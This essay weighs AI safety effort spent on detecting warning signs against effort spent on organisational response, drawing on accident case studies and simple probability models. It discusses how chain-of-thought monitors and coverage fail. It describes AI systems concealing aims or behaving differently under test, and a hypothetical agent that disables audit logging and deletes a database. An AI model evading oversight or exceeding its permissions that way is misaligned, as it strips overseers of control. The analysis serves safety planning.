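# Detecting AI warning signs versus acting on them: which deserves more safety effort

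## What is the choice between detecting warnings and acting on them?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of its work concerns warning signs. A warning sign is an observation, made before a harm occurs, that gives people reason to think the harm is more likely. Some people in the field develop methods for finding these signs in AI systems, and others work on what companies and governments do after someone finds one.

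A foundation with another million dollars to spend could pay a team to develop better tests for deception in language models, or to write rules on whom testers must tell when a test comes back positive and who may then shut the model down. A company that develops AI faces the same choice with its engineers and computing time, and a young researcher faces it with years of a career.

The case for the rules starts from accidents in other industries. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that investigators commonly find, after catastrophes, signals that people had missed or dismissed. The case for the tests is that an AI system, unlike a corroded pipe, might hide what is wrong with it. If it hid its aims, even a well-trained response team would have no warning to act on.

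### Five steps from danger to prevention

A warning can prevent harm only if five steps occur. The danger must leave a sign, and someone must observe it, recognise it as serious, and escalate it to a person with the power to act, who must then do so. These steps condense a more detailed list from the National Academy of Engineering, which says that a programme for managing accident precursors must identify possible threats in advance, then detect, filter and prioritise precursors as they occur, evaluate their causes, and put corrections in place.

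A precursor differs slightly from a warning sign. The academy defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents, so a precursor is part of how an accident happens. A warning sign only has to be informative about the risk. If a model writes "nobody checks this folder" in its notes, that is a good reason to worry even if the sentence plays no part in any later damage.

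In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to maintain its internal software. The agent has started switching off the audit log before certain jobs because they finish faster that way. In six weeks, it will delete a customer database during one of these unlogged jobs. The warning can fail to prevent the deletion at any of the five steps.

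1. No sign exists. The log service drops out several times a day for ordinary reasons, and the gaps that the agent causes look exactly like the rest. The agent writes nothing down about them. No method available to the company would tell the two apart.
2. A sign exists and nobody observes it. The agent does write down its plan, in plain English. The company owns a monitor that would flag the sentence, but runs it only on the products it sells.
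3. An engineer observes the sign and does not recognise it as serious. She saw the same flag twice in the spring, nothing came of it, and she closes the ticket.
4. She does worry, and posts a message in her own team's channel. Nobody on the team can stop the agent. The people who can are in the security department and do not read that channel.
5. The head of security reads the message. The agent is doing half the work on a release due on Thursday. He asks for another week of data and leaves it running.

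The day after the deletion, all five versions look much the same from outside, because in each the company failed to catch it. Their remedies have little in common, though. A better monitor could help with a gap that looks like every other gap, and a braver head of security could help when the problem is the deadline, but neither would fix the other problem.

The engineer who closes the ticket can have a sensible reason for doing so. The National Academy of Engineering calls precursors without accidents inherently ambiguous, because the fact that something went wrong is evidence of danger, while the fact that no accident followed is evidence of safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how an organisation that repeatedly favours the reassuring interpretation, under production pressure and after a run of successes, can gradually redefine its mounting warning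 signs as acceptable.

### What detection research includes

Detection research develops new methods for finding dangerous capabilities, aims or behaviour in AI systems. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into software with a known security flaw. Alignment audits examine what a model tends to do. Auditors put it in situations where it could deceive a user or cheat on a task, and they also look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for both methods because the model may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it.

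Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a second model can read those steps. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this to work:

- The written reasoning must exist, and the model must need it for complex problems.
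- It must be in readable human language.
- It must match the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour that shows in it.
- Reading it must add something to what a monitor could learn from the model's actions alone.

When several of these conditions fail together, Davies and Bearman treat the earliest broken link as the place where monitoring first failed. The same approach applies to the longer chain from danger to prevention, because there is no point in blaming the head of security for a sign that nobody observed. But all five conditions cover only the first two steps of that longer chain, existence and observation, so a company can meet them all and still leave the agent running until Thursday.

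### What work on organisational response includes

Organisational response is what people and institutions do after somebody observes a warning sign. It consists of recognising the sign, escalating it, deciding what to do and acting. Work on it is part research, part management and part lawmaking.

One tool is the pre-set trigger, a rule that a given finding requires a given action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default matters because it leads a responder who is unsure to stop the run instead of letting it continue while she investigates.

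However, triggers depend on definitions and data, and gaps in either create blind spots, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). One design fault it describes is a trigger that requires confirmed harm, which is useless against a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

Escalation rules specify who is told about a finding, how quickly, and who is told next if nothing happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for the findings of outside assessors. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Particularly serious concerns that everyone else had failed to address would go to a government body.

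Acting on a warning also requires someone with the authority to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) borrows from Toyota, where anyone on the production line may pull a cable to halt it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) Under the most cautious version of this policy, any staff member could immediately pause a training run, and the board would make the final decision on restarting it. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), discussing the red stop button beside an escalator, points out that anyone present can press it without cause, and that a needless stop can injure riders.

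Outside investigation brings in people whose careers do not depend on the developer's next release. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, which would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. These evaluators could find gaps in the monitoring, which is detection work, and check whether alerts reach a reviewer in time to act on them.

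Law can compel some of this. California's SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires developers of the most advanced models to regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But *The Law of Stop* finds that American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure and do not grant a power to interrupt a running system. These laws help with escalating warnings but leave acting on them mostly to the company.

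Some safety work involves neither detecting warnings nor acting on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave a hazard in place, but also that enforced permissions and automatic containment can block some harmful actions without anyone having to identify them. If the agent in the invented case had never had permission to access the audit log, nobody would have needed to notice a warning sign. Containment competes for the same money, so a funder choosing between detection and response should consider it too.

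### Methods that exist and methods that run

Detection coverage is how much of a developer's activity is monitored with existing methods. It is easy to confuse with detection research, and much of the disagreement over priorities depends on which of the two people mean by "detection".

Charnock and colleagues separate three things an assessor of a monitoring system should check. Monitor coverage is whether the system watches the activity. Monitor accuracy is whether it flags harmful behaviour in what it watches. Escalation and review is whether its flags reach someone in time. Improving accuracy often takes research. Coverage gaps tend to have more ordinary causes, such as exempt activity, a sorting rule that sends risky work to a weak monitor, or incomplete records.

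In the invented case, the company had a monitor that would have caught the agent but did not run it on that agent. This was an organisational failure, since catching the agent required no new science. Someone chose where to run the monitor or, more likely, nobody did. A post-mortem might still record "not detected", which could lead a reader to conclude that the science of detection needs more money. The same kind of failure was part of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them on the evaluations involved.

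Writers already treat coverage as a separate line of work, though not always under that name. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends further research into whether written reasoning can be monitored and, separately, investment in monitoring it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) includes "safeguard parity between products and evaluations" in a short list of organisational measures, alongside stop-work authority and escalation rules. This parity is a form of coverage because it gives a company's internal tests the same protections as its customers.

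The distinction between detecting warnings and acting on them is less clear when monitoring is expensive. Running the strongest monitor on everything costs a lot, so developers often run cheap monitors widely and save the strong ones for activity that looks risky. A researcher who makes a strong monitor ten times cheaper has done detection research, but the benefit is that developers can use it on more activity. A workable test is to call a failure organisational if the developer could have caught the problem simply by deciding to, with the methods and budget it had that week.

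### Dismissed, invisible and concealed

A dismissed warning is a warning sign that someone observed but that led to no adequate action. Examples include a closed ticket, a message sent to the wrong channel, and a request for another week of data. A plan in a file that no monitor read doesn't count, because nobody observed it. Hindsight makes accidents look more predictable than they were, so whether an action was adequate should be judged by what a competent person could have concluded at the time, with all the other tickets then open.

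An invisible failure is one that no method available at the time would have revealed beforehand. A failure that was invisible in 2024 may be visible in 2026 because somebody invented a method in between. Detection research mainly aims to invent such methods.

Strategic concealment is behaviour that an AI system chooses because it keeps overseers from learning something. An agent that switches off a log to hide its next step is concealing strategically, but one that does so to save time is not, even though its overseers learn just as little. Evaluation awareness makes concealment easier, because a system that can tell a test from real work can limit its misbehaviour to real work, but it is not concealment on its own. Overseers may still catch AI systems that conceal things, just as people who hide things get caught.

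### Where one more unit of effort does most

The binding constraint is the step at which extra effort would do most to prevent harm. A little arithmetic shows why this need not be the weakest step. Let *s* be the chance that a danger leaves a sign which available methods could pick up. Let *o* be the chance that somebody observes the sign if it exists, and let *r*, *e* and *a* be the chances of recognition, escalation and adequate action, each given that the step before it succeeded. If adequate action always works, the chance that a warning prevents the harm is

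P = s × o × r × e × a

With made-up values of *s* = 0.8, *o* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.25, P is 4%. Raising *o* by ten percentage points brings P to 4.8%, while raising *a* by ten points brings it to 5.6%, twice the gain. But if ten points of *a* cost three times as much as ten points of *o*, because boards are harder to change than monitors, then money spent on observation raises P more, even though action is the weaker step. To justify spending the next dollar on response, someone therefore has to show both that organisations respond badly and that the dollar would change how they respond.

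The formula leaves out how the steps affect each other. A more sensitive monitor raises *o* but may lower *r*. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a reporting threshold set too low can swamp a system with false alarms and persuade people that it has little value. Clearer evidence could also raise *r* by making managers more willing to act.

Concealment changes the result more than either of these. With the numbers above, flawless response (*r*, *e* and *a* all equal to 1) would raise P to 40%, while flawless detection (*s* and *o* equal to 1) would raise it only to 10%. But if the system hides well, so that *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, flawless response would raise P only to 5%, while flawless detection would still raise it to 10%. Detection then becomes the better improvement, even though the organisation hasn't changed. So the answer depends on how much of the harm worth preventing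 would come from systems that hide, and on how well they would hide.

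## How strong is the evidence that accidents follow dismissed warnings?

The argument for putting more effort into responding to warnings depends on the claim that, in past accidents, somebody saw the danger and the organisation did too little about it. Much of the research behind this claim goes back to Barry Turner, a British sociologist who read official inquiries in the 1970s to find out what disasters had in common. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), he analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years.

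### What Turner counted

Turner found that disasters develop slowly. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone connecting them. Then a single incident exposes the gap in the defences, and the disaster follows at once.

He grouped what goes wrong during incubation under four headings:

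- People hold false assumptions. They trust a fixed belief, concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or disregard complaints from outsiders.
- Information is hard to handle because the situation is complex and noisy, or because strangers are on the site.
- Violations of precautions pass unnoticed, sometimes because the regulations are out of date or nobody knows them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down the danger and don't act when things start to go wrong.

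Playing down a danger and disregarding a complaint are both ways of dismissing a warning, but most of the list describes people who never noticed the sign or misunderstood it. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's definition of the incubation network, which includes only events that "are not perceived or are misperceived". Turner thought an incident caused only by a wrong response to a recognised warning was more likely to be what he called an accident than a disaster. His model therefore can't show that disasters usually follow warnings that people understood and set aside, because its definition of the incubation network excludes such warnings.

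Later writers often describe Turner's finding more strongly than he did. Downer (2010) writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that Turner noted disasters were "invariably preceded by a legacy of unheeded warnings". By contrast, the abstract of *Drifting into failure* (2014) calls the growing risk during incubation "essentially unrecognised", which is closer to what Turner wrote. A reader who sees only the stronger version could easily think that managers in all 84 cases had received warnings and set them aside.

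Turner's evidence still bears on organisational response, which includes recognising a sign as serious. Choo lists Turner's reasons why people failed to attend to available information: it was buried in irrelevant material, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, or sometimes they took a passive attitude to it or failed to combine it with other information. None of these problems obviously calls for a new instrument, but an engineer who misreads a sign needs different help from a manager who understands it and carries on.

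Some of his cases do involve outright dismissal. The National Academy of Engineering cites two from the later edition of his book, a landslide of mine waste that killed 144 people and a rail-crossing accident that killed 11. In both cases, people outside the responsible organisations had foreseen the danger and complained, but received a high-handed or dismissive response.

### Warnings that stayed in another organisation

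The academy's project on accident precursors ran for seven months in 2003 and included a two-day workshop with people from aerospace, aviation, the chemical industry, health care and nuclear power. Its committee named six accidents with earlier signals, including the losses of two space shuttles and the Concorde crash of 2000. *Flirting with Disaster* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) adds that tyres had burst and penetrated Concorde's fuel tanks on five earlier flights. The paper argues that people in such cases had seen the signals but did not understand the threat.

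These examples were chosen to illustrate a point. The committee did not sample accidents and count how many had warnings, so its finding that such signals are "common" is not based on a measured percentage.

Two of its cases also don't fit the idea of a dismissed warning well. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A year and a half earlier, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had caught a similar stuck valve in time. Managers there documented the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside the plant.

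Something similar happened in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United alerted all its pilots, but no established channel carried the alert to TWA.

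In both cases, one organisation responded sensibly to a warning, but the accident happened to another that had never received it. A braver manager at TWA would have had no warning to act on. The missing step was passing the warning from one company to another, and after the TWA crash the aviation industry set up a shared reporting system to do that.

### Columbia at each of the five steps

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the leading edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot air entered the wing and melted its aluminium structure. The board's account of what NASA did between launch and re-entry,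 reprinted by Spaceflight Now, is detailed enough to follow the warning through all five steps.

Engineers reviewing the launch video noticed the foam strike at 9:30 the next morning, but they couldn't see the damage. Of the three camera sites in a position to film the strike, one had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one showed only the upper side of the wing. The board linked the decline in NASA's tracking to cuts in budgets and camera staff, which makes this a failure of coverage rather than technology.

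Within a day, opinions differed on how serious the strike was. The engineers who had studied the film had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. One contractor manager signalled that the strike was "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience and therefore more worrying. Senior managers had indicated, before any analysis started, that they saw no safety issue.

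The analysis that followed was hard to interpret. Boeing's engineers used Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It had been calibrated in tests with pieces of around three cubic inches, and the board's best estimate put Columbia's foam at 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overstated the damage in the calibration tests and didn't account for the tiles' tougher lower layer.

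The engineers used a similar model for the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one of their scenarios had debris hitting a panel at 21 degrees. But the model assumed ice, and foam is less dense, so they judged that the panel would hold. Some were uncomfortable with the extrapolation. Better detection methods would have helped in this case, because nobody had a tool tested for this kind of impact.

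The engineers' concerns were not escalated properly, although accounts differ on what went wrong. On the Sunday, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat-protection system, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew could inspect the wing, and never got an answer. The management team never heard a full account of the uncertainties in the damage analysis. There were also three separate requests for pictures from outside NASA. Choo writes that the mission management team cancelled all three because the requests had not come through the proper channels, and because the team did not think foam could pose a critical threat and feared a delay to the schedule. But Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that the team's leader did not know about the requests. If they were right, she can't have weighed the engineers' worry and rejected it.

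Linda Ham's team did know about the strike itself. NASA's rules required the team to meet every day during a mission, but it met five times in 16 days. On 21 January Ham, its chair, remarked that "there is not much we can do about it", which, if true, left little reason to look for damage. The board thought her attention had already moved to the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if its reasons for flying with foam loss proved unsound.

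Better decisions might not have saved the crew. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites could have detected the damage, according to CBS News. Tim Furniss, also covering the inquiry, wrote that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. Columbia is a strong example of poor response, and the board gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam as a cause. But a neglected lens and an untested model had also weakened the warning that managers received.

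### How Challenger's warnings looked at the time

Seventeen years earlier, NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger shortly after launch when a rubber seal (an O-ring) failed in one of its booster rockets. O-rings had partially failed on earlier flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against flying in the cold.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what engineers and managers knew before each flight. She found that the warning signs that look clear today were mixed, weak or routine at the time, and she rejected the view that managers knew the risk and took it anyway. A seal would be damaged on one flight, and then the next few flights would come back without damage. A problem that followed an unusually cold launch seemed unlikely to recur because such cold was rare in Florida. By 1985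 damage was so frequent that people treated it as an expected condition with a known safety margin.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA accepted slightly more damage each time, with an engineering argument for doing so, and each decision became the baseline for the next. In her account, the managers were largely following NASA's rules. *Barry Turner* quotes a passage in which she also stressed that competition, the agency's structure and its regulators had affected how information spread and how people interpreted it.

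In Vaughan's account, the organisation's response to warnings is still central to the accident, but the remedy is different. Punishing managers who ignored warnings would have done little at NASA, because managers there believed they had dealt with them. Somebody needed to look at all the flights together and ask why the definition of normal kept changing.

### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

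Anyone who reads an accident report already knows that the accident happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some participants nothing about the result. He told the others that one of the outcomes had happened, but gave each group a different outcome, so most of them were told a false one.

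On average, people who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Those who believed the British had won put it at more than half. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the effect persisted.

Because of hindsight bias, an investigator reading NASA's files after the Columbia accident will naturally notice the Crater model's result and pass over the reasons for doubting it. To the engineers on the Saturday after launch, it was an extreme output from a model they were using far outside its range. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they did not have.

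Some accidents may have had no usable warning. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that in complicated systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody can predict. Downer uses Three Mile Island as the standard example. A blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag hanging over an indicator light and a faulty indicator each looked trivial, and he argues that such events seem significant only in hindsight.

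The earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse counts against treating Three Mile Island as wholly unforeseeable. An important part of the accident sequence had already occurred at another plant, even if the full combination had not.

Downer adds another category, the epistemic accident, in which engineers act on reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight. Engineers had wrongly believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that any tear would stay confined to a small panel. Even this case is disputed, because the official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance, while the airline protested that it had met all the requirements.

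Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, while "a substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. The share of accidents with no usable warning is therefore probably well above zero, though nobody has measured it.

### The projects that did not fail

Even without hindsight bias, the sample would be a problem. Inquiries study disasters, and we can learn little from how many disasters had warnings unless we also know how many safe projects had them. Suppose an industry runs 1,000 projects, of which 300 show warnings and 10 end in disaster. Even if warnings were unrelated to disasters, we would expect about 3 of the 10 disasters to have had them.

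| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 291 | 300 |
| No warning | 1 | 699 | 700 |

An inquiry into the ten disasters would find that nine had warnings, but only 3% of the projects with warnings failed. The warnings are still informative, since a project with one was about 21 times as likely to fail as a project without. But a manager who stopped every project with a warning would stop 33 for each disaster prevented, and staff could soon start ignoring the warnings.

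The table also omits how often managers acted on the warnings, which is the most important number for choosing between detection and response. If they acted on 200 of the 300 warnings, and all nine disasters came from the 100 they dismissed, then dismissing a warning carried a 9% risk of disaster, and acting on one would look very effective. If they dismissed all 300, the risk was 3%, and we couldn't tell from the figures whether acting helps. The ten disaster files would contain nine dismissed warnings in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is true.

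The shuttle programme is a rough real example of this calculation. According to the National Academy of Engineering, foam debris had struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with images. NASA lost one shuttle that way, so about one or two strikes in a hundred were fatal. The strikes differed in size and location, and a better warning would have separated the dangerous ones from the rest. Even so, a 1% or 2% chance of killing seven people is too high to dismiss. Dismissing warnings is easier to understand when most come to nothing, but it can still be a bad decision when the possible loss is large.

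Research on accidents rarely includes safe cases. *A study of the precursors leading to 'organisational' accidents* (2014) looked for early indicators shared by 12 well-known disasters, using the official reports. This is a good way to generate ideas, but an indicator found in all 12 disasters might be just as common in plants that had no accident. Perrow also complained that investigations examine only the systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't.

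Intensive accident inquiries make the problem worse. The Columbia board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, who examined over 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. A similar search of a mission that landed safely would very likely turn up some unanswered emails and worried engineers too.

### Evidence from before the outcome

Documents written before an accident are less prone to hindsight bias because their writers did not know what would happen. In 1993, ten years before foam destroyed Columbia, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck published a risk analysis of foam breaking off the shuttle's tank, damaging the tiles and letting heat burn through on re-entry. They judged this likely enough to deserve attention. They had studied damage to the tiles, whereas the foam hit a carbon panel on Columbia, but they had identified the general danger using existing methods.

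After debris hit a shuttle in December 1988, NASA staff inspected and managed the problem much more diligently than they did in 2003. The Columbia board concluded that the agency's view of the danger had changed in between. The earlier response makes it hard to argue that nobody could have been expected to do better in 2003.

Choo describes two cases from outside engineering that also have a dated record. In one, a mid-1994 internal audit at Barings, a British merchant bank, criticised putting Nick Leeson in charge of both trading and processing the trades in Singapore. Four senior executives saw the recommendation to separate the roles. By February 1995 nobody had separated them, and losses of about $1 billion from unauthorised trades had bankrupted the bank. The audit had found the weakness even though Leeson was hiding his trades.

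The drug company Merck faced a more ambiguous warning. In a trial published in 2000, heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people taking its painkiller Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, a rival product. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. This was possible, but the result still gave Merck a strong reason to test that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Researchers called for further studies in 2001, and Merck did not carry them out. In 2004 a trial with a different purpose found that Vioxx doubled the risk compared with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

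All these cases still come from a list of things that went wrong. Experiments avoid that problem, because the researcher chooses who sees which outcome. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked participants to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

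In another task, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast dust storm. Those who had learned that earlier drives had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Some of that confidence could be reasonable, since a safe outcome is evidence of safety. Giving a manager credit for luck is harder to defend. These were exercises on paper, in which participants had no lives at stake and no superior to contradict. They support the claim that people discount near misses, but they don't show how often organisations do.

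Data on reporting are of limited help. Between 1983 and 1991, reports to the American aviation reporting system rose tenfold while accident rates stayed roughly constant, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Staff may have become more willing to report, and the steady accident rate does not show what would have happened without the reports. The National Academy of Engineering firmly believed that programmes for managing precursors are often worth their cost, but it knew of no comprehensive study comparing their costs and benefits.

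### How far the claim holds

This evidence does not show that most accidents follow a warning that somebody understood and dismissed. Turner mainly described signs that people missed or misread, and no study here counts how often each kind of failure occurs. A weaker claim is well supported: before many serious accidents, people using ordinary methods had already found some evidence of danger, but it was lost, misread, discounted or left in the wrong organisation. Barings, Merck and Columbia show that this can happen even when the evidence reaches senior people, and the experiments suggest one reason why.

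It is far less certain how many accidents a better response would have prevented. To estimate this, researchers would need to follow organisations that received similar warnings, whether or not they had an accident, and compare those that acted with those that did not.

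## Does the accident record imply that AI safety effort should shift?

Several researchers have applied the accident record to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Emilio Barkett and colleagues argue that work on AI risk has focused on how powerful or misaligned the systems might become, and has paid far less attention to whether the companies building them tend to drift towards failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a stronger claim about the past. They write that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance. The title alludes to *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.)

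Neither paper sets out to divide a budget. Together, though, they supply most of an argument for moving effort from detection to response:

1. Before most disasters, somebody knew about the hazard and the organisation did not act on it.
2. AI developers work under the same pressures as those organisations.
3. So when AI causes serious harm, the usual reason will be that a company failed to act on a warning.
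4. Most AI safety effort goes into technical work rather than into how companies respond.
5. So effort should move towards response.

Even if claims 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise. The claims are also less certain than they look.

### How well the claims hold up

Nobody has counted how many disasters followed a warning that somebody understood, but both papers add examples. Kroll and colleagues describe Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed after a run on its deposits.

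Barkett and colleagues use the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing had given this software more authority over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration raised concerns about the certification process, but their managers overruled them.

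In other cases in *Unsafe at any AUC*, developers did not see the danger at all. One set of developers built a model to allocate healthcare to high-risk patients, and used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed this. Acting on every warning would not have stopped the model's release, because they had no warning of this problem.

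It is also hard to show that AI developers are repeating the pattern. Barkett and colleagues name four pressures behind past disasters: pressure to ship, belief that past success proves safety, internal divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They think AI developers face all four at once, and point to safety researchers who resigned and said products had taken priority. But they concede this evidence "is not proof", because resignations and policy changes could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

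One proposed way to tell whether AI developers are learning or drifting is to look at what prompts them to revise their safety frameworks, the documents they publish on how they will manage catastrophic risks. The revisions should follow new safety information if the developers are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

A little evidence of this kind already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies, two of which issued new versions during the work. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with what competitors already do. Neither company clearly justified its changes,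 but Anthropic published extensive reasons when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

The DeepMind provision looks more like drift than learning, since it ties the company's standard to what others do. But three revisions are too few to apply the test, and a company can weaken its public wording without changing its internal practice, or weaken its practice without changing the wording.

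The prediction about future AI harm also depends on warnings about AI being as easy to read as warnings about machinery. Barkett and colleagues doubt that they will be. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behaviour in an AI system is often unclear. They say this increases their concern, "since what cannot be seen cannot be corrected". That is a good reason to worry, but also a reason to fund detection, as they accept. They ask funders to treat interpretability research as a prerequisite for safety and to fund it accordingly.

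Kroll and colleagues don't dismiss technical work either, but they argue that its value depends on who controls the decision. They ask what use a security test is if leadership routinely ships products that fail it. However, they deliberately set aside hypothetical future systems, so their argument doesn't address an AI that hides its aims.

### The premise that accident reports can't supply

The accident record implies that effort should shift toward response only if response is the step where extra effort would prevent the most harm. Accident reports show where losses occurred, but not how much harm extra effort would have prevented.

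Consider two invented industries that each face 1,000 dangers.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangers that somebody spotted | 850 | 975 |
| Warnings that led to adequate action | 250 | 875 |
| Accidents | 750 | 125 |
| Accidents after a dismissed warning | 600 | 100 |
| Share of accidents after a dismissed warning | 80% | 80% |

Investigators of either industry would report that four in five accidents followed a dismissed warning. But managers in industry A act on only 29% of the warnings they get, while those in industry B act on 90%.

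In industry A, acting on one more warning in every hundred would prevent about 8.5 accidents, and spotting one more danger in every hundred would prevent about 2.9. Response is clearly the better target unless improving it takes far more effort. In industry B the figures are 9.75 and 9.0, so whichever improvement takes less effort should probably come first.

### A model with two steps

The five steps from danger to prevention can be reduced to two. Let *d* be the chance that somebody detects a danger, and let *r* be the chance of adequate action once they have. (This *r* covers recognition, escalation and action together, so it is broader than the *r* in the earlier formula.) If adequate action always works, the chance of preventing the harm is

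P = d × r

Adding 0.05 to *r* raises *P* by 0.05 × *d*, and adding 0.05 to *d* raises *P* by 0.05 × *r*. So the value of improving response depends on how good detection already is, and vice versa.

| | *d* = 0.9, *r* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| P at the start | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Gain from adding 0.05 to *r* | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Gain from adding 0.05 to *d* | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With *d* at 0.9, improving response gains three times as much as improving detection. For equal increments, improving detection gains more when *d* is below *r*.

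If more than half of all accidents followed a warning that was detected but dismissed, then *d* must be higher than *r*. The condition is d(1 − r) > 1 − d, which means d > 1/(2 − r), and 1/(2 − r) is never smaller than *r* because (1 − r)² is never negative. A reliable count showing that most accidents followed dismissed warnings would therefore favour improving response over detection, assuming equal increments in each and dangers of the same kind. But nobody has made that count, and AI may bring dangers of a different kind.

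Suppose people detect ordinary dangers with *d* = 0.9 and concealed ones with *d* = 0.2, and *r* is 0.3 for both. Improving response then beats improving detection unless concealed dangers account for more than about 86% of the expected harm. On these numbers, someone who expects half of the harm to come from AI systems that hide should still favour response. But a person can accept everything in the accident record and still favour detection if they expect nearly all of the harm to come from such systems.

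A low *d* can also come from poor coverage. If a monitor catches 80% of the problems in the activity it watches, but the company runs it on only a quarter of its activity, *d* is 0.2. Raising the monitor's catch rate by ten percentage points would increase *d* to 0.225, while running it on ten percentage points more of the activity would increase *d* to 0.28.

### Costs, thresholds and better evidence

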